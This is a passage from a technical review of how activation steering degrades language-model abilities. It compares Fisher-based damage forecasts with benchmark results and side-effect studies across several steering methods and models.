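Using n = 2.3 instead of n = 2 changes a damage forecast only slightly. An equal mixture of two directions can be about 5% longer before it reaches the edge. The exponent n describes how directions combine, so it isn't comparable to the exponent of 2.43 in *In-Cell Learning*, which describes how damage grows with edit strength.

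### Forecasting from inside a plateau

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 80% and a steering vector raises its logit relative to "no". The logit gap grows by 0.05 per unit of edit strength α up to α = 4, by 0.5 per unit from 4 to 8, and not at all after that.

| α | Change in the logit gap | Forecast (nats) | Exact KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.0032 | 0.0031 |
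| 6 | 1.2 | 0.0072 | 0.089 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 0.013 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The forecast is accurate inside the plateau but too low by a factor of 19 at α = 8. Between α = 4 and α = 8, the forecast quadruples while the actual KL divergence increases about 80-fold. By α = 40, the forecast is too high because the output has stopped changing.

A steering vector strong enough to change the target behaviour has probably moved activations off the plateau on the prompts where it works. Activations on other prompts may still be on the plateau, so the forecast could be accurate for one ability and far too low for another. That would distort the predicted ranking of abilities by damage as well as the predicted amounts.

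Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's steering examples suggest how large useful edits are. A 20° rotation made Gemma-2-9B write about a woman, and a 30° rotation towards another direction made it write about poverty. These rotations move an activation by 35% and 52% of its length. In GPT-2 Small, the slope had already changed by 10% when the activation had moved by about 22% of its length, though the two models may have plateaus of different widths.

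### Where damage levels off

Xu and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss of utility at different steering strengths. They measured utility as the log-odds that the model gives either of two suitable answers, one expressing the steered concept and one its opposite. Their curve is

U(α) = b + β [1 + (α − α₀)²/L]⁻ᵏ

Utility peaks at α₀, and L and k control how quickly it falls. The bracketed term, raised to its power, is a rational quadratic function. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of α₀, L and k.

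Near the peak, the curve is approximately

U(α) ≈ b + β − βk(α − α₀)²/L

so utility falls with the square of the distance from the peak, as in a quadratic forecast. Far from the peak, the rational quadratic function approaches zero and utility levels off at b. The total loss can't exceed β, but the quadratic approximation has no upper limit.

Here are two curves with k = 1 and α₀ = 0. Both have the same quadratic approximation.

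| α | Quadratic approximation of the loss | Loss if β = 4, L = 4 | Loss if β = 40, L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.2 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 64 | 3.8 | 24.6 |

The curvature at the peak can't be used to predict where the loss levels off. At α = 8, the quadratic approximation is 17 times too high for one curve and 2.6 times too high for the other.

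Utility may not peak at α = 0. If it doesn't, a small edit in one direction improves utility, and a Fisher forecast can't show this improvement.

For steering vectors, the utility fits had R² values between 0.97 and 0.99 on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-IT, across tests of psychopathy, power-seeking and other concepts. Fits for weight changes were similarly close. But Xu and colleagues fitted these curves after steering the models and measuring utility. They did not predict any of the curves' parameters, six for shape and two for height, from the unedited model.

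The quadratic approximation never underestimates the loss on these curves, but a forecast made inside a plateau underestimates the loss just beyond the plateau's edge. The high R² values don't rule out plateaus, because a short plateau near α = 0 would have little effect on R² if utility fell much further at larger strengths. Averaging over prompts with different plateau widths would also smooth out the edges.

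Xu and colleagues found that the log-odds of the steered concept rise roughly linearly with edit strength α when α is small, then flatten. While both this linear approximation and the quadratic approximation for damage hold, halving α would halve the gain in log-odds but cut the forecast damage to a quarter. At larger strengths, reducing α might lose little of the intended effect, but it might not reduce the damage much either.

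### FishBack's check of the second-order forecast

Wang and colleagues derive how long an edit can be before the error in the second-order forecast might become too large. The error is at most C‖δ‖³ for some constant C, which gives a critical length of

r = ελ/C

where ε is the acceptable relative error and λ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the pullback Fisher metric G. In the small artificial models where FishBack's direction stayed accurate far beyond this length, r was between 0.0003 and 0.003.

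The forecast can still hold for an edit longer than r, because r is calculated for the least sensitive direction, where a third-order error is largest relative to the forecast. Edits in more sensitive directions can be much longer before the forecast fails.

The artificial models are an easy test. Each applies a random affine map followed by softmax, so the map's Jacobian is constant and the model can't have the kind of plateau found in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues say they also check the second-order forecast on real models, but they report no such comparison.

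### Errors that build up during generation

FishBack's experiments and the two plateau studies measure the effect of an edit at a single position. When a steered model writes a longer answer, it may also continue from text that the unedited model would never have produced. A next-token forecast on the original text omits the effect of this changed context.

The omission matters little for very small edits, which rarely change words, but it matters more as α grows. Suppose a mathematics solution has 20 steps, and steering gives each step a 1% chance of being wrong if all the earlier steps are right. A test that always supplies the correct earlier steps would find errors in 1% of steps. If the model writes the whole solution and every step after a mistake is also wrong, 10% of steps and 18% of final answers will be wrong. A real model might do better by correcting some of its mistakes.

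The KL divergence over a whole response limits how much accuracy can change. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance of a correct answer can change by at most

√(KL/2)

At a forecast of 0.001 nats per token, the limit is about 2 percentage points for a one-token answer and 32 points for a 200-token answer. If the true value is 0.01, the limit for the longer answer rises to 100 points, which rules out nothing. A small error per token can therefore make a forecast useless for long answers.

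### Improving forecasts for strong edits

The quadratic forecast can be improved without running the model again, because it already uses the rate r_y at which each token's logit changes with α. Adding αr_y to the original logits, applying softmax and calculating the exact KL divergence removes the error that comes from softmax. This method still assumes that the logits change at a constant rate, so it doesn't help with plateaus.

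Another option is to average the curvature over strengths from 0 to α:

KL ≈ ∫₀^α (α − s) vᵀG(h + sv)v ds

Here s is a strength between 0 and α, and smaller values of s get more weight. If G is constant, the formula gives the original forecast, ½ α² vᵀGv. It is exact for edits to the final activation. For edits at earlier layers, it omits the effect of changes in the Jacobian along the path, which can be large at a plateau's edge.

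The table shows these methods applied to the confident prediction after its logit gap has fallen by 4, and to the plateau example at α = 8.

| Method | Confident prediction (nats) | Plateau (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic forecast | 0.079 | 0.013 |
| Predicted logits with exact softmax | 0.39 | 0.012 |
| Curvature averaged over all strengths | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Exact KL | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Averaging the curvature across strengths predicts most of the damage in the plateau example, but estimating the curvature at each strength takes two runs of the edited model. Measuring the KL divergence at the intended strength takes only one, plus one run of the unedited model.

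Recomputing G along the path, as FishBack does, is more useful for choosing an edit than for forecasting its damage. In an early version for GPT-2 Small, computing the Jacobian took 768 backward passes and about 15 seconds per passage, and each of the 30 steps took another 1.5 seconds. Using the same Jacobian for every step therefore took about a minute, while recomputing it at each step would have taken over eight minutes.

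A few trial runs can show whether the quadratic forecast is still usable. If KL divergence at edit strength α is about four times its value at α/2, damage is growing quadratically. A much larger ratio suggests that the edit has left a plateau or that softmax has amplified the change, and a much smaller one suggests that the damage is levelling off. The test should use prompts for each ability separately, because their plateaus may end at different strengths.

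Trial runs could also be used to fit a rational-quadratic curve. For positive strengths, assuming that utility peaks at α = 0, the only unknowns are β, L and k once the unedited model's utility is known. Trials at three well-spaced strengths could be enough to estimate them, and a fourth could test the fit. The trials would include errors that build up during generation only if the steered model wrote complete answers, which would take about as long per question as running the benchmark.

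## Which abilities steering has been measured to degrade

A forecast of the damage to each ability has to match the change in benchmark scores. The largest collection of such scores comes from SteerScope, the set of tests in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* The study applied 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning for comparison, to Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. Each method is meant to make the model bring a given concept into its answers to unrelated questions. The study used 500 concepts for most tests and 50 for the slowest ones, and all the single-layer methods edited layer 20.

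SteerScope has eleven measures of side effects. Six measure abilities: knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE), mathematics (MATH), following precise instructions (IFEval), staying relevant to the question, and fluency. The others cover bias, truthfulness, and responses to harmful or harmless requests.

### Steering compared with prompting

For methods with adjustable strength, raising the strength generally increased both the concept's expression and the side effects. To combine the eleven measures, the study divided each loss by the measure's full range and took the average. A-PSR, which learns steering directions for every layer and adjusts their strength token by token, raised concept expression on the larger model by 1.30 on a two-point scale, with an average loss of 12%.

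No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also degrading abilities more on average. This average gives every measure equal weight, but the result hardly depends on that choice. Across a million random sets of weights, it held in 99.8% of cases on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger one. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, it held in 89% and 92%. An activation edit may therefore be better for someone who cares about only one ability.

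The ranking of methods also depended on the measure, though rankings agreed fairly well on the 9B model and less well on the 2B model. The rate of refusing harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most other measures. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* suggests that agreement is lower on the 2B model because it fails many questions even without steering, which hides some of the damage. Depth may also explain the difference, since layer 20 is 77% of the way through the 2B model but 48% of the way through the 9B model.

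### Knowledge

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered models towards eight behaviours, such as refusal and coordinating with other AI systems. For each method, they chose the steering strength that produced the behaviour most reliably, then tested the steered models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. CAA uses the difference between mean activations, PCA uses the direction in which contrasting pairs differ most, and their version of ITI uses the direction found by a linear classifier.

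| Model | Method | Knowledge (MMLU) | Reading (RACE) | Science (OpenBookQA) | Language (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | CAA | +0.1 | −0.3 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | PCA | −14.4 | −20.4 | −16.3 | +3.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | ITI | −5.3 | −9.6 | −5.4 | +0.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | CAA | +2.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | PCA | +0.4 | −4.1 | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | ITI | +1.4 | −3.0 | −2.6 | −2.4 |

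Steering with PCA severely damaged the 7B model's abilities, while steering with CAA barely affected them. When the target was coordinating with other AI systems, PCA lowered MMLU accuracy from 66% to 49% and CAA left it at 66%. CAA also had the larger effect on the target behavior, raising the probability of the target answer from 0.37 to 0.52, compared with 0.49 for PCA. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each method's direction, because PCA may simply have moved the activations further. PCA ran at a strength of 20 and CAA at 1, and the two methods scale their vectors differently.

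On Qwen2.5-7B, the same PCA method at the same strength lowered MMLU accuracy only from 68% to 67%. It also failed to increase the target behaviour, whose probability went from 0.47 to 0.46. The edit may have been too weak to affect this model, so the result is poor evidence that Qwen resists damage.

The behaviour being steered can matter as much as the method. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B prompts telling it to be dishonest or dismissive, then used steering to restore honesty or compassion. They compared three methods:

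- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Target steering checks how far each token's activation lies along the honesty or compassion direction. If it falls below a boundary, the method moves it to a fixed high value.
- Mirror steering uses the same boundary but moves each activation in proportion to how far below it lies.

The next table gives the honesty or compassion score out of 100 and the accuracy on MMLU. Without steering, MMLU accuracy was 82.2%.

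| Method | Honesty score | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Target steering lowered MMLU scores by 16 points when it promoted honesty but by only 4 when it promoted compassion. Herbster and colleagues explain that many neutral tokens, including those in MMLU questions, fall below the honesty boundary on this model, so the method edits text unrelated to honesty. Honesty steering with the same method preserved capabilities on Qwen3.6-27B.

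Honesty and compassion steering also differed in strength and layer. The target for honesty steering was 36 standard deviations above the average honest response, and the target for compassion steering was 24 above the average compassionate response. These settings could account for some of the difference in damage.

The Fisher forecast for target steering has to include the boundary. Let ρ be an activation's position along the unit steering direction v, m the boundary and s the target. Ignoring interactions between token positions, the forecast is

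½ E[ (s − ρ)² vᵀG(h)v, counted only where ρ < m ]

The forecast must be averaged over the benchmark's own tokens. Suppose the model is equally sensitive on two sets of prompts, and the edit moves activations by the same distance whenever they fall below the boundary. If 90% of tokens fall below it in the first set and 10% in the second, the forecast damage is nine times larger for the first. As with concept erasure, forecasting damage on MMLU requires knowing both the Fisher matrix for MMLU and how far the edit moves MMLU's activations.

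### Editing one token or all of them

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly compares edits applied in different places. The edits are meant to make a model trust a supplied document when it contradicts what the model learned in training. Both of the main methods compared change features from sparse autoencoders. SPARE, an earlier method, changes many features at several layers, while KPI, the paper's own method, selects between 8 and 15 in total.

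Each edit was tested on MMLU twice, first applied only to the last token of the prompt and then to every token. These are the accuracies for features selected on Macnoise, one of the study's two datasets.

| Model | No edit | SPARE, last token | SPARE, all tokens | KPI, last token | KPI, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4 | 64.3 | 30.1 | 64.2 | 62.5 |
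| Gemma-2-9B | 69.6 | 68.9 | 23.0 | 69.6 | 67.1 |

SPARE did no harm when applied at one token but caused severe damage when applied at all of them. The second-order forecast allows for such a jump because edits at different positions are added together before squaring, but a forecast computed for the last token alone would miss it.

KPI did much less harm, but how much depended on the features selected. With features selected on the other dataset, NQ-Swap, editing every token at the same strength multiplier lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by 9.4 points instead of 2.4.

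### Mathematics

Editing only the last token left MMLU scores almost unchanged but lowered scores on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The standard errors are about 1.3 points.

| Model | No edit | SPARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 33.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.6 | 53.0 | 61.0 |

An MMLU score changes only if the edit makes a different letter the most likely, even though the model predicts its answer from the edited token. On GSM8K, the edited token comes just before a long written solution. The edit has many chances to cause a mistake there, because later tokens attend to the edited token and to any words the edit changed.

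On Gemma-2-9B, SPARE also damaged mathematical ability more than KPI did, even though it made the model follow the document in only 43% of conflicts, compared with 76% for KPI. Increasing the strength of a given method may increase its side effects, but a more effective method can still do less harm than a less effective one.

SteerScope measures mathematical ability on the easiest of the five levels in MATH, with solutions of up to 1,024 tokens. Since errors can build up, its results may understate the damage to performance on problems that need longer solutions.

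### Language understanding

Steering can damage a model's reading ability much more than its knowledge. Ding and colleagues used PCA to steer Llama-2-7B-chat towards a preference for short-term reward. All three benchmarks below have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Share of the advantage over guessing that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65 | 49 | 60% |
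| RACE | 57 | 32 | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 47 | 25 | 0% |

The model no longer beat chance on the science questions, but it kept over half of its advantage over chance on general knowledge. This difference is partly obscured when scores are given in percentage points, since OpenBookQA fell by 22 points and RACE by 25. A forecast could get the ranking wrong simply because one benchmark starts closer to chance.

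The opposite pattern appears on Qwen2.5-7B. Steering towards refusal with ITI lowered GLUE by 17 points, from 78% to 61%, but lowered RACE, MMLU and OpenBookQA by only 3 to 5 points. Steering towards self-awareness with the same method and strength raised GLUE by one point. The refusal edit raised the probability of the target answer only from 0.62 to 0.65, so a forecast based on how well an edit works would have missed the GLUE loss. This makes the loss a good test case for Fisher information computed for a specific ability.

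Zhang and colleagues also tested reading comprehension on documents that agreed with the model's stored knowledge. With features selected on NQ-Swap, SPARE lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 100% to 76.8%, while KPI lowered it only to 99.2%. They had picked questions that the unedited model answered correctly, so steering could not raise the score. The comparison between SPARE and KPI is fair, but both drops would probably be smaller on a random sample of questions.

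### Instruction following and fluency

SteerScope uses another language model to score each answer from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the question and how fluent it is. The table shows changes on Gemma-2-9B-it for 50 concepts in English. DiffMean, like CAA, adds a difference of mean activations. S-PSR, LoReFT, HyperSteer, ReFT-r1 and SSV learn their edits by training.

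| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| S-PSR | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| SSV | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

S-PSR, LoReFT, HyperSteer and ReFT-r1 express the concept about equally well, but ReFT-r1 loses almost three times as much relevance as S-PSR. HyperSteer loses the least fluency of the four, though the difference is small and some of it may be noise, and it loses more relevance than S-PSR or LoReFT. SSV does a lot of damage and has very little steering effect.

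A loss of relevance doesn't always mean a loss of ability. The fixed prompt tells the model to include the concept even if it is unrelated to the question or makes no sense. When the model follows this prompt, its answers lose 0.51 points of relevance and become slightly more fluent. Some of the relevance lost under steering is likewise intended by the researchers. IFEval better tests whether the model can still follow instructions, because a program checks whether the answer meets specific requirements.

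The same edit can do more damage in other languages than in English. On Gemma-2-2B-it, DiffMean raised concept expression by 0.31 in English and by the same amount, on average, in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. But it reduced relevance by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency by 0.26 and 0.58. Of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare, 11 reduced relevance more outside English, and 9 reduced fluency more. If the model is less certain of its next word in these languages, its Fisher information may be higher there, so a forecast could in principle predict the extra damage, but it would need prompts in each language.

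Fluency can also get worse over a conversation, which a test on single replies would miss. In ten-turn conversations with an upset user, Herbster and colleagues found that uniform compassion steering increased the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply from about 4% to 18%. Mirror steering caused no such rise.

### When weak steering improves a score

SteerScope found that some weak edits raised scores on abilities they were not meant to affect. To find out why, SteerScope reversed the direction of the edits and measured MMLU again on Gemma-2-2B-it. The gains disappeared or turned into losses, which suggests that they depended on the direction of the edits and that not just any small disturbance would have helped.

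The first-order term in the loss (the slope times the edit strength) changes sign with the edit, so it predicts both the gain and the reversal. A Fisher forecast leaves that term out, so it can't predict either one.

Gains that only disappeared when the direction changed are weaker evidence. With so many methods and strengths, some will score above the unedited model by luck, and those gains would also disappear with a different direction. Gains that turned into losses are harder to explain by luck. The test also covers only one benchmark and one model.

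*Does Steering Break Your Model?* attributes the effect to links between the concepts and the ability. But SteerScope's MMLU scores are averaged over 500 concepts, and unrelated slopes would tend to cancel across that many. A gain that remains after averaging suggests that a method's vectors share something besides their concepts, perhaps a direction that makes the model more likely to answer in the expected way.

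*FaithSteer-BENCH* includes a measure close to this slope. Ding and colleagues took the gradient of the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's logit, averaged it over questions, and computed its cosine with the steering vector. For refusal on Llama-2-7B-chat, the absolute cosine was 0.086 for ITI and 0.078 for CAA. Average capability fell by 11.3 points with ITI and rose by 1.5 with CAA, so the small difference in cosine can't explain the result. The absolute cosine omits the sign of the overlap and the length of the edit, both of which help determine the first-order change.

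### Lost ability or broken output

A model can score low because it no longer knows the answers, or because it knows them but fails to give them in a usable form. When Zhang and colleagues applied SPARE to every token, the models produced strings resembling web addresses. Gemma-2-9B also scored exactly 22.95% on MMLU with two different sets of features, as it would if it picked the same letter for every question. These models scored low because the edit had made them unable to take the test, not because they had forgotten two thirds of what they knew.

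SteerScope partly avoids this problem on MMLU and SuperGLUE by comparing the logits of the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. A steered model that favors one answer letter would still score badly. On MATH and IFEval, the model must write a full response, so incoherent text, an unfinished solution or a badly formatted answer counts as a failure. If an edit lowers MATH scores more than MMLU scores, the cause may be that mathematical ability is more fragile or that the ability to write a full response is.

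To separate the two, researchers could give the steered model a correct solution up to the final number and compare the logits for that number with and without the edit. This would test whether the model can still finish the calculation, but not whether it can find the solution by itself. They could also report how many answers were unusable.

A steered model can also lose knowledge while its text stays readable. With target steering for honesty, Llama-3.3-70B's answers to questions about its own mistakes scored 87 out of 100 for coherence, compared with 95 for the honest model without steering, but its MMLU accuracy fell by 16 points.

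Benchmarks on which the unedited model does badly can also be misleading. Llama-2-7B-chat scored only about 32% on GLUE before steering, although most GLUE tasks have two possible answers. Steering with PCA raised the score to 39% for some behaviours while severely damaging every other ability. The rise may only mean that the model went from making a consistent mistake to answering more randomly.

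### When noise is as large as the effect

Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

| Test | Noise | Changes that are hard to tell from noise |
|---|---|---|
| *FaithSteer-BENCH* | Scores for the same unsteered model vary by up to 3 points | Nearly all of CAA's average changes |
| MMLU in Zhang and colleagues | Standard error of about 0.4 points | SPARE and KPI on the last token |
| GSM8K in Zhang and colleagues | Standard error of about 1.3 points | KPI on Gemma-2-9B |
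| MATH and IFEval in SteerScope | Standard error of up to about 1.6 points for 1,000 answers | Differences of 2 or 3 points between methods |

I calculated the SteerScope figure from the number of answers, assuming they are independent. The study's own confidence intervals account for the choice of concepts but not for extra randomness in training, the generated text or the judge's scores. Its judge follows the design of an earlier benchmark, AxBench, where the judge's scores correlated at 0.58 with people's scores. People agreed with one another about as well, at 0.57, but that check used only five people and 30 responses each.

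In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, the 7B Llama model scores higher on MMLU than the 13B one (66% vs. 59%), which is another reason to doubt the exact scores. The sample of questions may be small or unusual, so the large drops are more trustworthy.

Noise is a bigger problem for testing forecasts than for comparing methods. A Fisher forecast applies to one vector, but SteerScope uses only 20 MMLU questions and 20 mathematics problems per concept. At 50% accuracy, the standard error for a single concept would be about 11 points. Averaging over hundreds of concepts gives a reliable figure for a method, but doesn't show which vectors caused the damage. Detecting a 3-point drop from one vector with a standard error of 1 point would take about 5,000 questions per ability if the answers before and after the edit were independent, or fewer if most answers stayed the same.

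## Tests of forecasts made before steering

Six searches of arXiv, three of which mentioned Fisher information, found no study that compares Fisher-based forecasts of damage to specific abilities with drops in benchmark scores. The searches covered only arXiv, so such a study may exist elsewhere.

The closest studies forecast how steering one behaviour changes others, or how widely a steered feature disturbs other features. More studies predict whether steering will work at all, which is a separate question from whether it does damage.

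### A matrix of 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviours, such as empathy, humour, refusal strictness and persistence in debugging. They built a steering vector for each one and tested the vectors on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They applied each vector to 96 prompts at five strengths and sampled four answers each time, or about 128,000 steered answers per model. A separate language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

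For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line to the score of behaviour j against the strength of vector i. The matrix entry M_ij is the average slope over the prompts, which is positive if steering with vector i strengthens behaviour j and negative if it weakens it.

Between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour. Of these vectors' effects on other behaviours, 33% to 50% were statistically significant, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points. The largest effect on Gemma-3-4B came from a vector for explaining policies clearly, which raised the initiative score by 1.09 points. About 64% of the variance in the matrix came from a single pattern, in which many scores moved together as answers became either more elaborate or more terse.

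These are judged behaviours, not benchmark abilities. For example, the debugging persistence score depends on whether an answer explores several explanations for a bug, even if it doesn't fix it. The closest match to a benchmark is the score for following format instructions, which resembles IFEval but relies on a language model's judgement. The researchers also limited the strengths to a range where the text stayed fluent, so the matrix leaves out the severe damage that strong edits can cause.

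Fitting straight lines also hides the kind of damage that Fisher information predicts. The steering strengths ran from negative to positive. If a score is 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 2.9 and 2.6 at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the fitted slope is zero, even though steering lowers the score by up to 0.4 points in either direction. The matrix therefore measures mostly first-order effects, which the Fisher forecast leaves out, and misses symmetric second-order ones. Ong and colleagues checked for curvature and found it real but small, though they checked only pairs that already had a significant slope.

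### The propagation forecast

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict the matrix without steering the model:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers, with judged scores for all the behaviours.
2. Record the activations at the layer where the vector will go in, and at another layer four or five layers later.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. For each behaviour j, fit a probe r_j whose dot product with the later activation predicts the judged score.
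5. Forecast the effect of steering i on j as ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩.

Wv_i estimates how the steering vector changes the activation at the later layer. Its dot product with r_j estimates how much that change raises the score for behaviour j.

This closely resembles the first-order term for a benchmark question. In the notation used for the pullback Fisher metric, an edit αv raises the log-probability of the right answer y by α⟨Jv, w_y − w̄⟩ to first order. W takes the place of J, and r_j that of w_y − w̄. For a benchmark with known answers, one can compute J and w_y − w̄ from the model instead of fitting them. W may also differ from J, because W describes how activations vary together in ordinary text, while J describes how later layers respond to a change.

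To test the forecast, the researchers held out one steered behaviour at a time and compared its predicted effects with the measured ones. The table gives the average rank correlation.

| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of steering vectors | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Cosine similarity after evening out the variance | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe without W | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
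| Propagation, ⟨Wv, r⟩ | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Probe with the real change in activations | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Measured effects of the most similar vector | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The propagation forecast beat the other methods that need no steering, but it was far below the limit set by noise. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes recognised well. Over all 67 behaviours, the forecast's correlations fell to 0.221, 0.299 and 0.267, and on Gemma-3-12B the probe without W did slightly better.

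Most of the error came from the probes. Replacing Wv with the real change in activations improved the forecasts only on Gemma-3-12B. But refitting the probes to the measured side effects of other vectors raised the correlations to between 0.65 and 0.70. The change in activations therefore contains much more information about side effects than a probe trained on ordinary text can extract.

Among the 10% of effects predicted to be largest, the propagation forecast gave the correct sign in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases on the three models. Always guessing the more common sign was right 50% to 58% of the time. Cosine similarity gave the correct sign for 66%, 75% and 67% of its own largest predictions, and the differences between the two methods could be due to chance. The main advantages of propagation are that it gives better rankings and can cover behaviours that have no working steering vector.

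### Limits of cosine similarity

Researchers often look for side effects by computing the cosine of the angle between two steering vectors, expecting vectors that point in similar directions to have similar effects. In Ong and colleagues' tests on held-out behaviours, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several modified versions explained 23%.

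One reason is that the side effect between two behaviours often depends on which one is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. A stricter test confirmed nearly all of these opposite-sign pairs on the Gemma models and 46 of 53 on Qwen2.5-7B. The cosine, like any symmetric measure of similarity, is the same whichever vector comes first, so it must give at least one wrong sign for every such pair.

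The propagation forecast can give opposite signs because it represents the steered behaviour by a steering vector and the affected behaviour by a probe. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, and

v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0.6, 0.8), r_A = (1, −1), r_B = (0.5, 1)

Steering A has a forecast effect of 0.5 on B, while steering B has a forecast effect of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 on A. The cosine is 0.6 in both cases.

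Weighting the similarity by a Fisher matrix G would leave it symmetric, because v_AᵀGv_B equals v_BᵀGv_A. With a separate Fisher matrix for each ability, the predicted damage to ability B from vector A depends on v_AᵀG_B v_A, and the predicted damage to A from vector B depends on v_BᵀG_A v_B, so the two can differ in size. But neither can be negative, so the forecast still can't predict that one edit helps and the other harms.

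Ong and colleagues also tested a popular safety check, which measures the cosine similarity between a steering vector and the model's refusal direction. Higher similarity was not associated with a larger rise in refusal. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, and their confidence intervals ruled out any correlation above 0.19. Low similarity is therefore poor evidence that a vector will leave refusals unchanged.

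### Why some behaviours change more than others

The affected behaviour alone explained 45%, 34% and 49% of the variance in the size of side effects on the three models, while the steered behaviour explained only 8%, 15% and 5%.

Ranking behaviours by how much other steering vectors changed them on average is a surprisingly effective way to forecast effects. Of the top five behaviours in this ranking, 42% to 54% are among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the propagation forecast. However, it needs results from earlier steering experiments, and the full set took roughly 200 GPU-hours per model to generate and score.

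An ability-specific Fisher might provide a similar measure of general sensitivity without any steering. For a random edit of length α in d dimensions, the average forecast for ability k is

½ α² tr(G_k) / d

where tr(G_k) is the sum of the diagonal entries of G_k. An ability with a large trace should be sensitive to edits in general. This is an inference from the formula and not a measured result.

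Their matrix couldn't be used to test this inference as it stands. All 67 scores come from the same answers to the same prompts, so a Fisher matrix averaged over those prompts would be the same for every behaviour. Benchmarks for arithmetic and translation have separate prompts, so they could have different Fisher matrices. Some of the variation between behaviours may also come from the scoring scale, since a score already close to 4 has little room to rise.

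Another of their results is closer to a test of a Fisher-like forecast. They ranked steering vectors by the length of Wv and compared the ranking with each vector's average side effect, finding correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. The squared length, vᵀWᵀWv, has the same form as the Fisher expression vᵀJᵀHJv, but with W in place of J and the identity matrix in place of H, so every direction at the later layer gets equal weight.

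The correlation between COAST and accuracy that Nguyen and colleagues reported came mostly from differences in edit strength. Here all the vectors had the same length before scaling, so the comparison is mainly between directions. Strength still matters, because the researchers used smaller maximum strengths for more disruptive vectors. After adjusting for this, the correlations on the three models were 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the lowest was not statistically significant. So a quadratic measure fitted to unsteered text can help rank vectors by their total side effects, at least on the other two models, but a single number per vector isn't enough to tell which abilities are at risk.

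### Screening sparse-autoencoder features

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* asks which features are safest to steer. The study took 300 features from each of four models and added each feature's direction to the last token of short Wikipedia passages. It measured two properties of the result:

- Stability is high if steering changes the logits in a similar way in every passage.
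- Collateral spread is the number of features at a later layer that change by more than a small threshold.

Before steering, the study computed several kinds of predictor. Crowding measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with those of its nearest neighbours. The logit footprint measures how much the direction would change the logits if it passed straight to the output. Other predictors describe how often the feature is active and which other features are active at the same time. A regression combined these predictors but excluded how strongly the feature normally activates.

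| Model | Strongest single predictor | Its rank correlation | Combined forecast of spread | Combined forecast of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Crowding | 0.47 with spread | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-70M | Logit footprint | 0.39 with spread | 0.61 | 0.59 |
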